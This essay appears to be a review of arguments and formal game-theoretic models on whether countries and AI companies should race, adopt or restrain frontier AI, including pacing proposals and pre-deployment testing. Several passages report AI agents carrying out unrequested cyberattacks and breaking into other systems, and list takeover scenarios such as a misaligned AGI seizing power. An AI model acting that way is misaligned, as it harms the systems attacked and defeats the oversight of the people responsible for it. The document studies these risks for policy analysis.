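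Narayanan and Kapoor make the fullest argument that a society that strengthens its defences might be safer than one that restricts AI. When they call AI "normal", they mean that it resembles electricity or the internet, which transformed society gradually and under human control. They distinguish inventing new AI methods from developing products, and both from the slow adoption of those products. In their view, most benefits and risks come from deployment, so faster progress in the laboratory would not by itself produce a sudden shock. The break-ins of 2026 are awkward for this argument because the agents that hacked other companies belonged to OpenAI and Anthropic rather than to careless customers.

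They also see no obvious reason for countries to compete by lowering safety standards for AI products, because accidents mostly harm the country that allows them. They point out that nuclear weapons caused an arms race while nuclear power did not. But their analysis excludes military AI, where American and Chinese officials have the strongest reasons to race.

On misuse, they argue that a model often has too little information to identify harmful requests. A request for a persuasive email looks the same whether it comes from a marketer or a fraudster, and the fraud becomes detectable only when the attacker combines the email with stolen personal data and a fake website. They therefore think training models to refuse harmful requests will always be a weak defence, and they would put the main defences at the later steps an attacker has to complete. These would include email filters and secure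 browsers against fraud, and checks on buyers of dangerous materials against biological weapons.

They contrast resilience with nonproliferation, which means limiting who can obtain powerful AI through licences, export controls or bans on open-weight models. They consider nonproliferation brittle because a single leak or a cheaper training method could defeat it, leaving society with no other defences ready. If everyone relies on a few approved models, a flaw in one also exposes all its users, much as flaws in Microsoft Windows once let worms spread across the many computers running it.

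Narayanan's slides, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, summarize the essay's policy as "Improve resilience, promote diffusion." The essay is more careful and mostly recommends measures that would help whatever AI turns out to be, such as early warning systems and protection for whistleblowers. But Narayanan and Kapoor admit that open model releases and wide access to powerful AI could make a superintelligent system harder to control. They would pursue these measures cautiously and be ready to change course.

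They have since defended the thesis and narrowed part of it. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they told readers not to adopt their view merely because OpenAI's GPT-5 had disappointed them, since one product is weak evidence about the long run. By the same reasoning, one impressive model would not refute the thesis.

In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) asked whether AI was normal after all. He accepted that AI would change employment slowly but thought its dangers might justify extraordinary government action. Narayanan and Kapoor replied with a more important clarification in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute). They said that their argument about misuse had never depended on slow adoption, because an attacker does not have to retrain a workforce or reorganise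 a company. Their argument depends instead on whether a new capability helps attackers or defenders more.

Narayanan and Kapoor's best evidence that defenders can benefit comes from software security. For years, automated tools have found security flaws at a scale no human could match. Anyone could download the tools, and defenders, who know their own systems better than outsiders do, came to use them routinely. Before security improved, teenagers took down major websites. Narayanan and Kapoor expect trouble again, especially for schools, hospitals and power grids.

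They also accept that restricting access can help briefly. But open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones, so restriction can gain a few months at most, which governments should use to repair weak systems. So far governments have done little of this. Narayanan and Kapoor call the policy response "underwhelming" and blame a US federal government that struggles to pass laws and coordinate its agencies. This is a serious problem for the adoption-first case, because a government can promote AI this year and put off the defences indefinitely.

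### What the case takes for granted

The adoption-first case depends on a small lead never being decisive. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies. Electricity did not improve itself, but if AI systems take over AI research, a lead of a few months could grow quickly, and Ding's history would be a poor guide. Ding's supporters can answer that a country would need factories, trained soldiers and willing institutions before even a very capable system gave it much power, and that a rival's nuclear deterrent would still work in the meantime. This answer is weaker the faster AI improves.

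Wider adoption can also help fund frontier development, contrary to what the argument assumes, because frontier companies need customers. Jackson says that American investment in advanced AI already runs to hundreds of billions of dollars a year, which developers must eventually earn back. Microsoft, which sells AI to businesses worldwide, spent about $80 billion on AI infrastructure and equipment in 2025, according to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*. A government that persuades every ministry and hospital to subscribe to the newest American models is helping to fund the next ones. It could send less money to the leading laboratories by favouring cheaper models from behind the frontier, as Klaassen and McDonald's argument would allow. But many of those models are open-weight, and users can remove their safeguards.

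The case ultimately depends on whether the models that spread are safe enough. Narayanan and Kapoor can argue that models' refusals of harmful requests were never a strong defence, so losing them matters less than critics suppose. This argument is persuasive for fraud, where email filters already exist and a failure costs money. It is much less persuasive for pathogens, because Narayanan and Kapoor still list better screening of synthetic biology orders among the things governments need to do.

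## The argument that restraint should come before either

Supporters of an adoption-first strategy usually deny that a small lead in AI could be decisive. The main academic advocates of restraint grant, at least for the sake of argument, that it could be, and conclude that this makes a race too dangerous. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) make the fullest case in *Against racing to AGI*. They define a country as racing when the main aim of its frontier AI policy is to reach AGI before anyone else. They argue that racing is against the country's own interest, even if it wins.

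They define a catastrophe as at least 100 million deaths or something comparably bad, and they see five ways in which AGI could cause one:

- An AGI with the wrong goals takes power from people.
- Whoever controls an obedient AGI uses it to dominate everyone else.
- A country starts a war to stop a rival from getting AGI.
- One disruption after another weakens society until it collapses.
- People gradually hand over power to AI systems, each of which does what its user wants.

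Better alignment would remove only the danger of an AGI with the wrong goals. Wide use of AI, like racing, could cause repeated disruption and a gradual handover of power, so an adoption-first strategy does not avoid these dangers. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think the remedies are partly political. Laws and treaties need time and public debate, which a secretive race would not allow.

### Racing and safety research

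Aschenbrenner expects alignment research to make a race survivable. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that racing weakens this research, and explain why with a model from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. A developer's safety range is the level of capability it can build or deploy safely. Its capability frontier is the level it has reached. Safety research extends the range, ordinary AI research advances the frontier, and the developer is safe as long as the frontier stays within the range.

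A test showing that a company's next model could deceive its overseers is useful only if the company can then stop, and a company in a race may feel that it can't. Much of safety research consists of tests like this. Other methods, such as getting useful work out of a model that nobody fully trusts, work only up to a certain level of capability, so they also depend on someone being able to stop there.

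Racing also leaves less time for safety research. If it doubles the speed of development, researchers might have six months rather than a year to learn from the newest model before a more capable one arrives. Competition also draws people and computing power away from safety.

Supporters of racing can answer that researchers need advanced models, both to study and eventually to help with the research, so slowing AI down would slow alignment research too. But a slower pace gives researchers more time with every model, including the advanced ones. This reply depends on time being about equally useful at every level of capability. If researchers would learn more from a month with a nearly dangerous model than from a year with a present one, the best plan might be to hurry now and stop later, roughly as Aschenbrenner proposes, though that still requires a leader able to stop.

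### The decision matrix

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum oppose a view on which AI development is a prisoner's dilemma. Each country does better by racing, no matter what the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start from this model and revise it three times. The model's payoff numbers represent how good each outcome is for a country, and only their order should be given much weight.

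| Version | Neither races | One races alone (racer / other) | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 / 0 | 2 |
| After adding the risks of a race | 3 | 4 / 0 | 1 |
| After doubting that the winner would dominate | 3 | 3 / 0 | 1 |
| After adding the benefits of cooperation | 5 | 3 / 0 | 1 |

In the top row, a country does better by racing whether its rival holds back (4 rather than 3) or races (2 rather than 0). Adding the risks of a race makes mutual racing worse but does not change what each country should do.

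They then assign a lower value to winning alone, because the winner may not be able to dominate anyone. Dominance might require being many steps ahead, and rivals could steal the winner's model or sabotage its data centres. A very fast takeoff might produce a large enough lead, but it would also make it more likely that nobody controlled the result.

The bottom row is a stag hunt, named after hunters who can catch a stag only if none of them leaves to chase a hare. Holding back is now the best response to a rival that holds back (5 versus 3), but racing is still the best response to a rival that races (1 versus 0).

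Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that racing stops being the dominant strategy in the second-to-last revision of their matrix. But with those numbers, a country still loses nothing by racing if its rival holds back, and gains if its rival races. Restraint becomes attractive only in the final revision, which raises the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 5 on the grounds that cooperation, and perhaps deterrence, would reduce the risks. Someone who doubts that cooperation could achieve much has little reason to accept that change.

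They are themselves unsure about MAIM-style deterrence, partly because better algorithms would eventually let developers do without the large data centres that a rival could attack.

### Why a decisive lead invites attack

Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, address people who think that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. Like Hendrycks and colleagues, they conclude that a nuclear-armed rival would then have reason to attack the project before it finishes. They consider three ways in which the United States might avoid this:

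- **China does not understand what superintelligence would mean.** Then China is not racing, and the United States has no need to race either.
- **The United States keeps its project secret.** This is unlikely to work, because the data centres, power use and supply chains would be hard to hide.
- **China expects to win.** Then the race is close, and neither side has time to spare for safety.

Espionage creates a similar bind. If China can steal the work, the American lead disappears, and if China can't, it has more reason to attack.

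If the same assumption holds, losing control of the AI would be more dangerous. An AI that could defeat any army would threaten everyone if it escaped, and one that improved fast enough to outpace every rival would be especially hard to control. Even if the AI stayed under control, it would give a few people the means to take over their own country.

Restraint is still hard for one country alone. Katzke and Futerman imagine a case in which American leaders see a 10 percent chance of losing control if they build superintelligence, and a 20 percent chance that China will build it if they don't. If they consider a Chinese superintelligence as bad as losing control, they go ahead. An agreement would have to lower the chance that China builds it.

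Katzke and Futerman think this is possible because they also see the situation as a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma. In their example, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each country, racing alone 2, mutual racing 1, and holding back alone 0. Taken literally, these numbers mean a country should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. With Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's final numbers, the threshold is one in three. A country needs less trust to justify holding back when a race looks worse compared with mutual restraint.

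Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, warn that a country that races could lose the race, provoke a war or lose control of its AI. They are less confident than Katzke and Futerman that a race would lead to war, because leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and it is hard to imagine either country attacking a nuclear power over research that looks harmless. An attack would be more likely if one side's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. A race could also increase the risk that a crisis over Taiwan, the source of many of the world's advanced chips, becomes a war.

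This is the more plausible account, since *The Manhattan Trap* assumes that governments would recognise the threat early and respond rationally. The paper's argument also mostly does not apply to milder frontier-first policies, because Katzke and Futerman accept that a country can seek a general technological lead without racing to superintelligence.

These papers are not independent, because they share authors. The same two people wrote *Against racing to AGI* and, with Rendall, the 2026 paper. One of them, Dung, also wrote *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* with Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026). That paper argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium.

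### The turn inside the industry

In July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier". It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building better ones. A copy of the list posted by akrolsmir (2026) shows 1,134 signatories on 28 July, 267 of them anonymous. Fortune (2026) reported more than 1,300 by September, including senior researchers at OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic.

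The blogger thezvi points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the letter asked for the means to slow down later, not for a slowdown now. The reason for involving governments, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), is that no single company can risk slowing down alone. The US government had already held back individual models. Fortune (2026) reported in July that Anthropic had suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6.

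Amodei went further in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei called on the industry to improve its models more slowly, so that safety work could keep up. He gave two reasons. AI systems had begun to help build their successors, and OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for in an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He warned that within six to twelve months, more capable misaligned agents could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He thought that even "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk if developers spent it on alignment. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* sets out his plan:

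1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee, so that they can check its training and safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, including China.

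Amodei does not want companies to stop training models. He wants to keep chip controls and prevent theft and unauthorised distillation so that China cannot use the slowdown to overtake the United States.

Anthropic committed to the outside evaluators, and Sam Altman, head of OpenAI, promised the same. Elon Musk of xAI wrote "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. But Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither Altman nor Musk fully endorsed the plan. According to Fortune, OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training after their agents took unauthorised actions, but both were reportedly still working on more powerful models. This would be expected if no company can slow down alone, but commercial interest would explain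 it equally well.

Some supporters of restraint think Amodei asks for too little. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) argues that the size of the risk depends on how developers build AI and how societies govern it. thezvi replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic is still racing to superintelligence and that even its best practices are inadequate. More than 50,000 people have signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute that the AI Safety Newsletter describes as a call for a moratorium on superintelligence.

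### Slower research with faster use

Restraint at the frontier need not mean using less AI. The July letter concerns automated AI development, and the treaty that Katzke and Futerman propose would cover only frontier general-purpose projects. A government could therefore limit work on the next generation of models while helping hospitals and factories use the present one. Klaassen and McDonald claim that most industries can gain a lot from models close to the frontier, and Amodei thinks safety researchers can still learn a great deal from current models. Both views support this combination.

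Combining restraint with adoption would reduce what countries give up, because they would still benefit from AI in the meantime. But the extra sales would help fund new models, which would give companies more reason to resist the limits. The combination would also do nothing about dangerous models that already exist, such as Mythos.

Musk has suggested nearly the opposite. He thinks research is unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. This might reduce misuse, but it would do less to prevent loss of control, since OpenAI's agents got out of control during a test, not while customers were using them.

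### Whether China would race anyway

If China is going to race whatever happens, American restraint could give it the lead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think nobody can be certain that China will, and that American racing makes Chinese racing more likely. They do not say what a country should do if it were certain. They cited several pieces of evidence that no race was under way in 2025, including relatively low government investment in frontier systems, the movement of researchers between leading laboratories and countries, and the many frontier models with open weights. Rendall and colleagues add that China does not talk or behave, at least in public, as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first.

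This evidence applies more to governments than to companies, since leading companies in both countries are openly pursuing AGI. American policy has also moved closer to racing since 2025, most recently with the Super Intelligence Force. It is easier to defend the narrower claim that China has not made an irreversible choice and that American behaviour can still influence it.

Amodei's conditions make this harder. Chip controls make a slowdown safer for the United States, but in China they look like containment. The Global Times, quoted by Alberto, called his proposal an attempt "to curb China's AI development" and preserve American dominance.

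### Verification and the cost of delay

Critics also doubt that countries could check whether a rival was holding back. Katzke and Futerman answer that in a stag hunt a country cheats only if it expects the other to cheat, so inspections only have to make restraint likely. They cite Coe and Vaynman's finding that arms control is rare mainly because inspections thorough enough to prove compliance can also expose military secrets. Katzke and Futerman think superintelligence is an easier case because a project would need enormous data centres that rivals could observe from outside, and countries could keep these separate from the computers that run their military AI.

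Rendall and colleagues may be too optimistic about telling a dangerous project apart from ordinary business, because in 2026 the companies closest to superintelligence are also selling their frontier models to the public. They expect better algorithms to make it possible, in the long run, to build superintelligence on widely available hardware. Limits that countries can verify might gain time but not last indefinitely, so they put more hope in shared safety research. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because it did not want its rival to have an accident either.

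Delay also means that some people die before a cure arrives. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that researchers learned to cure a few years later. Whether a delay is justified depends on how much risk it removes. A delay that lowered the chance of a catastrophe killing 100 million people by one percentage point would save a million lives on average, so it would do more harm than good if it kept cures from many more people than that. If the catastrophe were human extinction, the same reduction would save about 80 million lives on average, not counting future generations. Nobody has a reliable estimate of how much risk an extra year or two would remove.

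## What formal models of a race predict about caution

Katzke and Futerman, among others, use decision matrices that give each country two choices, with payoffs that are rough judgements. Other researchers have built models in which developers choose how careful to be or how fast to go. Most of these researchers look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices where no player can do better by changing only its own. Their models are useful for finding out which assumptions make a racer careful, but not for estimating how dangerous AI is.

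### How much safety a lead buys

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model, still cited in later papers, in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c and picks a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

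A team gets a payoff of 1 if it builds a safe AI, and 0 if anyone's AI causes a disaster. If a rival builds a safe AI first, the team gets 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the rival. A team with e = 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with e = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams that know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. The leader wants to be as safe as it can while still winning, so it has to work out when the follower would undercut it:

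1. If the leader picks safety s, the follower can win only by picking a level just below s − Δ. Its AI would then work with about that probability, so undercutting is worth about s − Δ.
2. If the follower lets the leader win, the AI is safe with probability s, and the follower then gets 1 − e. Letting the leader win is therefore worth s(1 − e).
3. Undercutting pays if s − Δ is greater than s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > Δ/e.

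The leader therefore sets s = Δ/e, or s = 1 if Δ/e is more than 1. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula.

| Lead (Δ) | Enmity (e) | Leader's safety (s) | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | 40% |

In the middle row, the follower could win with a safety level just under 0.2, which would be worth about 0.2 to it. Letting the leader win is worth 0.4 × 0.5, which is also 0.2, so the follower has no reason to undercut.

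This supports the frontier-first claim that a larger lead leaves more room for safety. But halving the follower's enmity raises the leader's safety as much as doubling the lead does, and the leader's own enmity has no effect. If the United States leads, the relevant enmity is how much China fears an American win. Suppose chip controls widen the American lead from 0.2 to 0.3 but also raise Chinese enmity from 0.5 to 0.8. The leader's safety then falls from 0.4 to 0.375.

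The paper also varies the number of teams and what they know. It draws each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. A high μ means that skill matters more than cutting corners. With μ = 2, the paper's formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows every team's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
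| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Adding teams to a race usually makes a disaster more likely. The exception is when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win when it has many rivals.

In this model, the race is always safest when teams don't know where they stand. A leader that knows a rival is close behind has to cut its precautions, whereas a team that doesn't know its position has less reason to. By this reasoning, publishing exact estimates of the gap between American and Chinese models could be harmful. But each team in the model makes only one decision and can't react to what a rival does later, and the value of information changes when teams can react.

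### Racing or pacing when rivals can respond

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time, from a full stop to a maximum of 1. A safety threshold, representing progress in alignment research or public preparedness, rises at a fixed speed g below 1. There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster can strike at any moment, and the chance rises or stays the same as that firm moves further above the threshold. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Until then, a firm's profit grows with its own capability at rate α and shrinks with its rival's at rate β.

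The firms can race, or they can pace themselves by advancing only as fast as the threshold. Which they do depends on the effective hazard, a single number for how dangerous a permanent race would be if it began at the threshold. Take α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, values that the paper uses in one of its examples:

- **Effective hazard below 0.5.** Permanent racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing is not. If both firms race, their profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β) = 0.5 than if both pace, and this outweighs the danger.
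- **Between 0.5 and 1.** Racing and pacing are both equilibria. The firms would rather pace together, but a firm that slows down while its rival races gives up profit growth of (1 − g)α = 1.
- **Above 1.** Pacing is still an equilibrium, but racing no matter what is not. The danger is now great enough that a leader would gain by slowing for a while even if its rival never did.

In the middle range, the same firms facing the same danger can end up in either outcome, depending on what they expect of each other. With an effective hazard of 0.9, a leader whose rival always races gets 0.3448 by racing and 0.3396 by slowing down for a time, so it does better by racing, though only by about 1.5 percent.

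Faster safety progress makes pacing easier because firms give up less by keeping to the threshold, while impatience makes it harder. A leader that starts too far above the threshold races forever, because it would lose too much by waiting for safety to catch up. An agreement that would have held early on may therefore fail later.

The pacing equilibrium is hard to reconcile with Aschenbrenner's plan to use part of a lead for safety work and remain ahead. In that equilibrium, when the leader slows down, the follower keeps racing until it catches up, and both pace only after the leader has lost its whole lead.

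Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that each firm sees its rival's models only when the rival deploys them, after a lag L. A firm that breaks an understanding to pace can race unseen for that long and gain a lead of L(1 − g). With g = 0.5, six months of secrecy would give it a lead worth three months of full-speed work. In the middle range, firms keep pacing only if the lag is short enough, and the longest lag that allows this depends on the hazard. If the hazard is constant above the threshold, and firms discount the future at the paper's example rate of 3, raising the hazard from 0.75 to 0.9 more than doubles the longest lag, from about 0.27 to 0.61 in arbitrary units of time.

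Openness is therefore harmful in *Racing to the Precipice* but helpful in the newer model, where firms can respond to a rival's sprint with one of their own. The prospect of that response deters them from sprinting. The newer model seems closer to the real situation, in which companies train one AI system after another and watch each other closely. It also supports Amodei's proposal to place outside evaluators inside AI companies, because evaluators who report on unreleased systems shorten the lag.

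### When the size of the disaster stops mattering

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a bleaker conclusion. In the model, two countries are deciding whether to deploy AGI first. The AGI is worth V and costs I to build. It is safe with probability π, and otherwise it causes a disaster that does damage D to each country. The country that comes second gets a share S of the value.

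- Deploying first is worth (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I.
- Coming second is worth SπV − (1 − π)D.

The expected loss from a disaster, (1 − π)D, appears in both lines because a disaster hits both countries, so it cancels when a country compares the two lines. Going first is therefore better whenever (1 − 2S)πV is greater than I, however large D is.

For example, let V = 100, π = 0.5, D = 200, I = 10 and S = 0. Deploying first is worth 50 − 100 − 10 = −60, and coming second is worth −100. Each country would therefore rush to deploy first, even though it expects this to make it worse off. Tan calls the range of values for which this happens the "suicide region". Here it runs from V = 20 to V = 220. If D rises to 2,000, the region runs from 20 to 2,020, so a worse disaster widens the range in which countries race against their own interest.

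The comparison leaves out a third outcome, in which nobody deploys and both countries get 0. Tan assumes that the race is already under way and that the rival will deploy unless the other country deploys first. If the rival might hold back, the size of the disaster matters again. In the example, a country that waits loses 100 only if its rival deploys, while a country that deploys first loses 60 for certain. Waiting is therefore better as long as the country thinks its rival is less than 60 percent likely to deploy. With D = 2,000, the losses are 1,000 and 960 and the threshold rises to 96 percent, so a worse disaster makes restraint easier, as in a stag hunt.

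Tan contrasts his paper with a 2025 RAND study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, who model the choice before a race begins. They find that cooperation can be stable if the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of moving first. The two papers therefore differ less in their mathematics than in whether they assume the rival has already decided to race. Rendall and colleagues observe that China does not appear to be racing to superintelligence, which is evidence against applying Tan's result to the two governments yet.

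Tan's model also includes the frontier-first fear that a rival would be less careful. Suppose a country believes its own AGI would be safe with probability 0.6 and its rival's with probability 0.5. Going first then has an extra benefit of 0.1 × D, which is 20 in the first example and 200 in the second. Tan calls this the saviour premium. Each country can believe that its own AGI would be the safer one, in which case a greater fear of disaster makes both hurry more.

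Tan proposes either making whoever deploys an uncertified AGI pay for it or sharing the prize. The payment would have to be 2D, and he accepts that nobody could put up that much. Aschenbrenner's offer to share the peaceful benefits of AI is a version of the second remedy, but in the example the share would have to be about 48 percent for countries to wait as long as their joint interest requires, and Aschenbrenner did not suggest sharing that much.

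A risk that falls only on the winner has a different effect. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) analyses a two-company game whose rules *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) sets out. The companies choose safe or unsafe development in each of at least five rounds. After the fifth round and each later one, the race has a 20 percent chance of ending. Unsafe development always earns more in that round, but a company's unsafe choices increase the risk that, if it wins, it will suffer a setback and lose everything. For a company that is unsafe throughout, this risk is p.

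| Average result for a company | Rival always safe | Rival always unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Always safe | 59 | 5.4 |
| Always unsafe | 121.6 × (1 − p) | 68 × (1 − p) |

If companies can choose only between these two policies, both being unsafe is the only equilibrium when p is below 0.515, and both being safe is the only equilibrium when p is above 0.921. Between those values, either outcome is an equilibrium. At p = 0.7, for example, a company does better by matching its rival. Against a safe rival it gets 59 by being safe and about 36 by being unsafe, while against an unsafe rival it gets 5.4 by being safe and about 20 by being unsafe. Private risk deters unsafe behavior, but with a prize this large, mutual caution can last only if an unsafe company is more likely than not to lose everything.

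### How much of the pressure comes from the prize

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, quantifies the reasons companies race. In his model, three identical laboratories go through a takeoff period, which runs from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Gan assumes that at full speed this period lasts 18 months and carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. He takes both assumptions from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and presents them as a scenario, not an estimate.

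Delay gives safety research more time, so it can reduce the risk. Gan asks how much one more month of delay across the industry would have to reduce the cumulative hazard, a running total of the danger, before a single laboratory chose to slow down. His answer is about 8.3 percentage points, which has three parts:

| Reason for not waiting | Points a month |
|---|---|
| Money is worth more if it comes sooner | 0.25 |
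| A laboratory counts only a third of the danger that its own speed adds | 0.50 |
| Arriving earlier improves its chance of winning the market | 7.5 |

A racing laboratory would wait only if doing so cut the cumulative hazard by at least 8.3 points, enough to lower a 75 percent chance of catastrophe to about 73 percent. A single rule delaying all three laboratories would require a cut of only 0.25 points, because it would leave each one's chance of winning unchanged.

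| Arrangement | Computing power spent on making AI more capable | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three laboratories race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| They compete, but speed does not affect who wins | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| One rule for all three | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| One rule, with a delay of at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

If only one laboratory adopts the 0.06 percent limit, its rivals cut their share from 50 to 35 percent. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57 percent, about a quarter as large a drop as a common rule would bring. The chance rises with the number of competitors, from 53 percent with two laboratories to 81 percent with four.

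Gan also applies the model to the White House accord, which provides for audits but does not limit speed. If audits led every laboratory to spend 25 percent of its computing power on safety instead of 5 percent, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to about 54 percent. Part of the benefit would disappear because the laboratories would respond by racing harder.

The figure of 7.5 points depends on Gan's assumption that racing laboratories spend half their computing power on capability research. He set the market's reward for arriving early at the level that would make them do so, rather than measuring it. The share of the gap between racing and a common rule that is attributed to the contest also depends on the order of the calculation. Removing the contest first closes 91 percent of the gap, but removing it second closes only 39 percent. If full speed carries a 25 percent chance of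 catastrophe instead of 75 percent, the figures are 69 and 20 percent. The finding that one laboratory's restraint achieves much less than a rule for all is more useful than any exact percentage, because it follows mainly from the prize going to whoever stays fast.

### What the models imply for each strategy

The adoption-first claim that being first is not decisive matters a great deal because a smaller prize leads to more caution in nearly all of these models. Roussel and colleagues let two countries choose between a race, with a safety level of 0.85, and a moratorium, with a safety level of 1. A country gets 1 if it wins safely and 1 − W if it loses safely, where W is the winner's advantage. Two evenly matched countries that both pause can each expect 1 − W/2. If 0.85 is the chance that a racer's AI is safe, a country that raced and was certain to win could expect 0.85. So if W is below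 0.3, each country does better when both pause than it would by racing to a certain win. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) assumes the opposite, that countries care more about relative capability than about safety, and finds that they cut safety to the lowest workable level.

But an adoption-first government can also make the prize larger. In Gan's model, the contest is weaker when customers can easily switch to a later product, and halving the contest's strength lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 49 percent. A government makes switching harder if it ties other countries to its chips, cloud services and standards. Ding's marathon would therefore reduce the pressure to race, but Sacks's aim of having 80 percent of the world on American technology could increase it.

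Frontier-first supporters can cite *Racing to the Precipice* to argue that a lead permits caution, and Tan to support their fear of a careless rival, but neither result favours simply going faster. A lead helps only to the extent that it grows faster than the rival's fear of losing, and the saviour premium pushes both countries towards early, dangerous deployment.

The models support restraint by agreement much more strongly than restraint by one side. They also suggest that an agreement will fail if the parties think the danger is small, because the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model race whenever the hazard is low. Gan's best common rule almost stops capability research for nearly six years, which is far more than Amodei has asked for. A version that limits the delay to 12 months is closer to Amodei's "extra year or two", but it still leaves a 47 percent chance of catastrophe in a scenario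 where the chance was initially 75 percent.

### What the models leave out

Each of these models has one kind of player. Gan's model and Fudenberg and Koh's model are about companies, while Tan and Roussel and colleagues treat each country as a single decision-maker. In the actual contest, companies compete within countries that also compete with each other. The US government could impose Gan's common rule on American laboratories, which would remove the contest among them but not the contest with China. His model doesn't include foreign rivals. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China, but unlike the firms in their model, governments have aims besides profit and can use chip controls or sabotage.

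Disasters in these models are also all or nothing. In reality, smaller accidents may come first, and they could change what people believe and what governments do. The models leave out responses like OpenAI's decision to pause some training after its agents broke into other systems. Tan discusses such accidents, or "warning shots," and predicts that they will not stop a race, because they only raise each side's estimate of D, which cancels out. Like the rest of his argument, this prediction assumes that the rival will not hold back. If the rival might hold back, a frightening accident could persuade both sides to wait.

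The models' largest omission for comparing the two strategies is misuse by outsiders. Deploying an AI can cause a disaster in some of these models, and Gan's laboratories serve customers, but none of the models includes a terrorist who can download an AI and remove its safeguards. This omission affects Gan's most surprising result, that laboratories would slow to the pace of the common rule if each published every advance in capability immediately. None could then get ahead, and each would bear the full danger that its research added. Gan notes that real releases come late, leave some research private and also reach foreign rivals. But the danger he models is misaligned AI, so in his model, publishing a method that made it easier to design a pathogen would only increase safety. These models can help assess whether racing reduces caution, but they cannot be used to test whether worldwide adoption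 puts dangerous capabilities in more hands.

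## Whether competition has shortened safety testing

In most formal models of a race, developers under pressure cut their precautions. Pre-deployment testing is a good place to check whether this happens, because it takes time and outsiders sometimes learn how much. The evidence is mixed. By 2025 OpenAI had reportedly cut its testing from months to days, but in 2026 it twice paused training of its newest models and held back one it had planned to release.

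### Why testing takes time

A computer can run a standard set of test questions through a model in hours. Finding out what the model can do at its best, which researchers call eliciting its capabilities, takes much longer. A model that fails to break into a practice network might succeed with better tools, more computing power or a hundred more attempts, so testers who stop after the first failure can underestimate it.

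Expert red-teaming is slow because it depends on specialists, and more computing power can't replace them. It takes a virologist, for example, to judge whether a model's advice on growing a virus would really help an attacker. Outside evaluators also need time to learn how a company's systems work, and they need a model close to the one it will release. The company then has to fix whatever the testers find and test again. If it allows only a week for all this, it may find a serious problem and have to either delay the release or ignore the problem.

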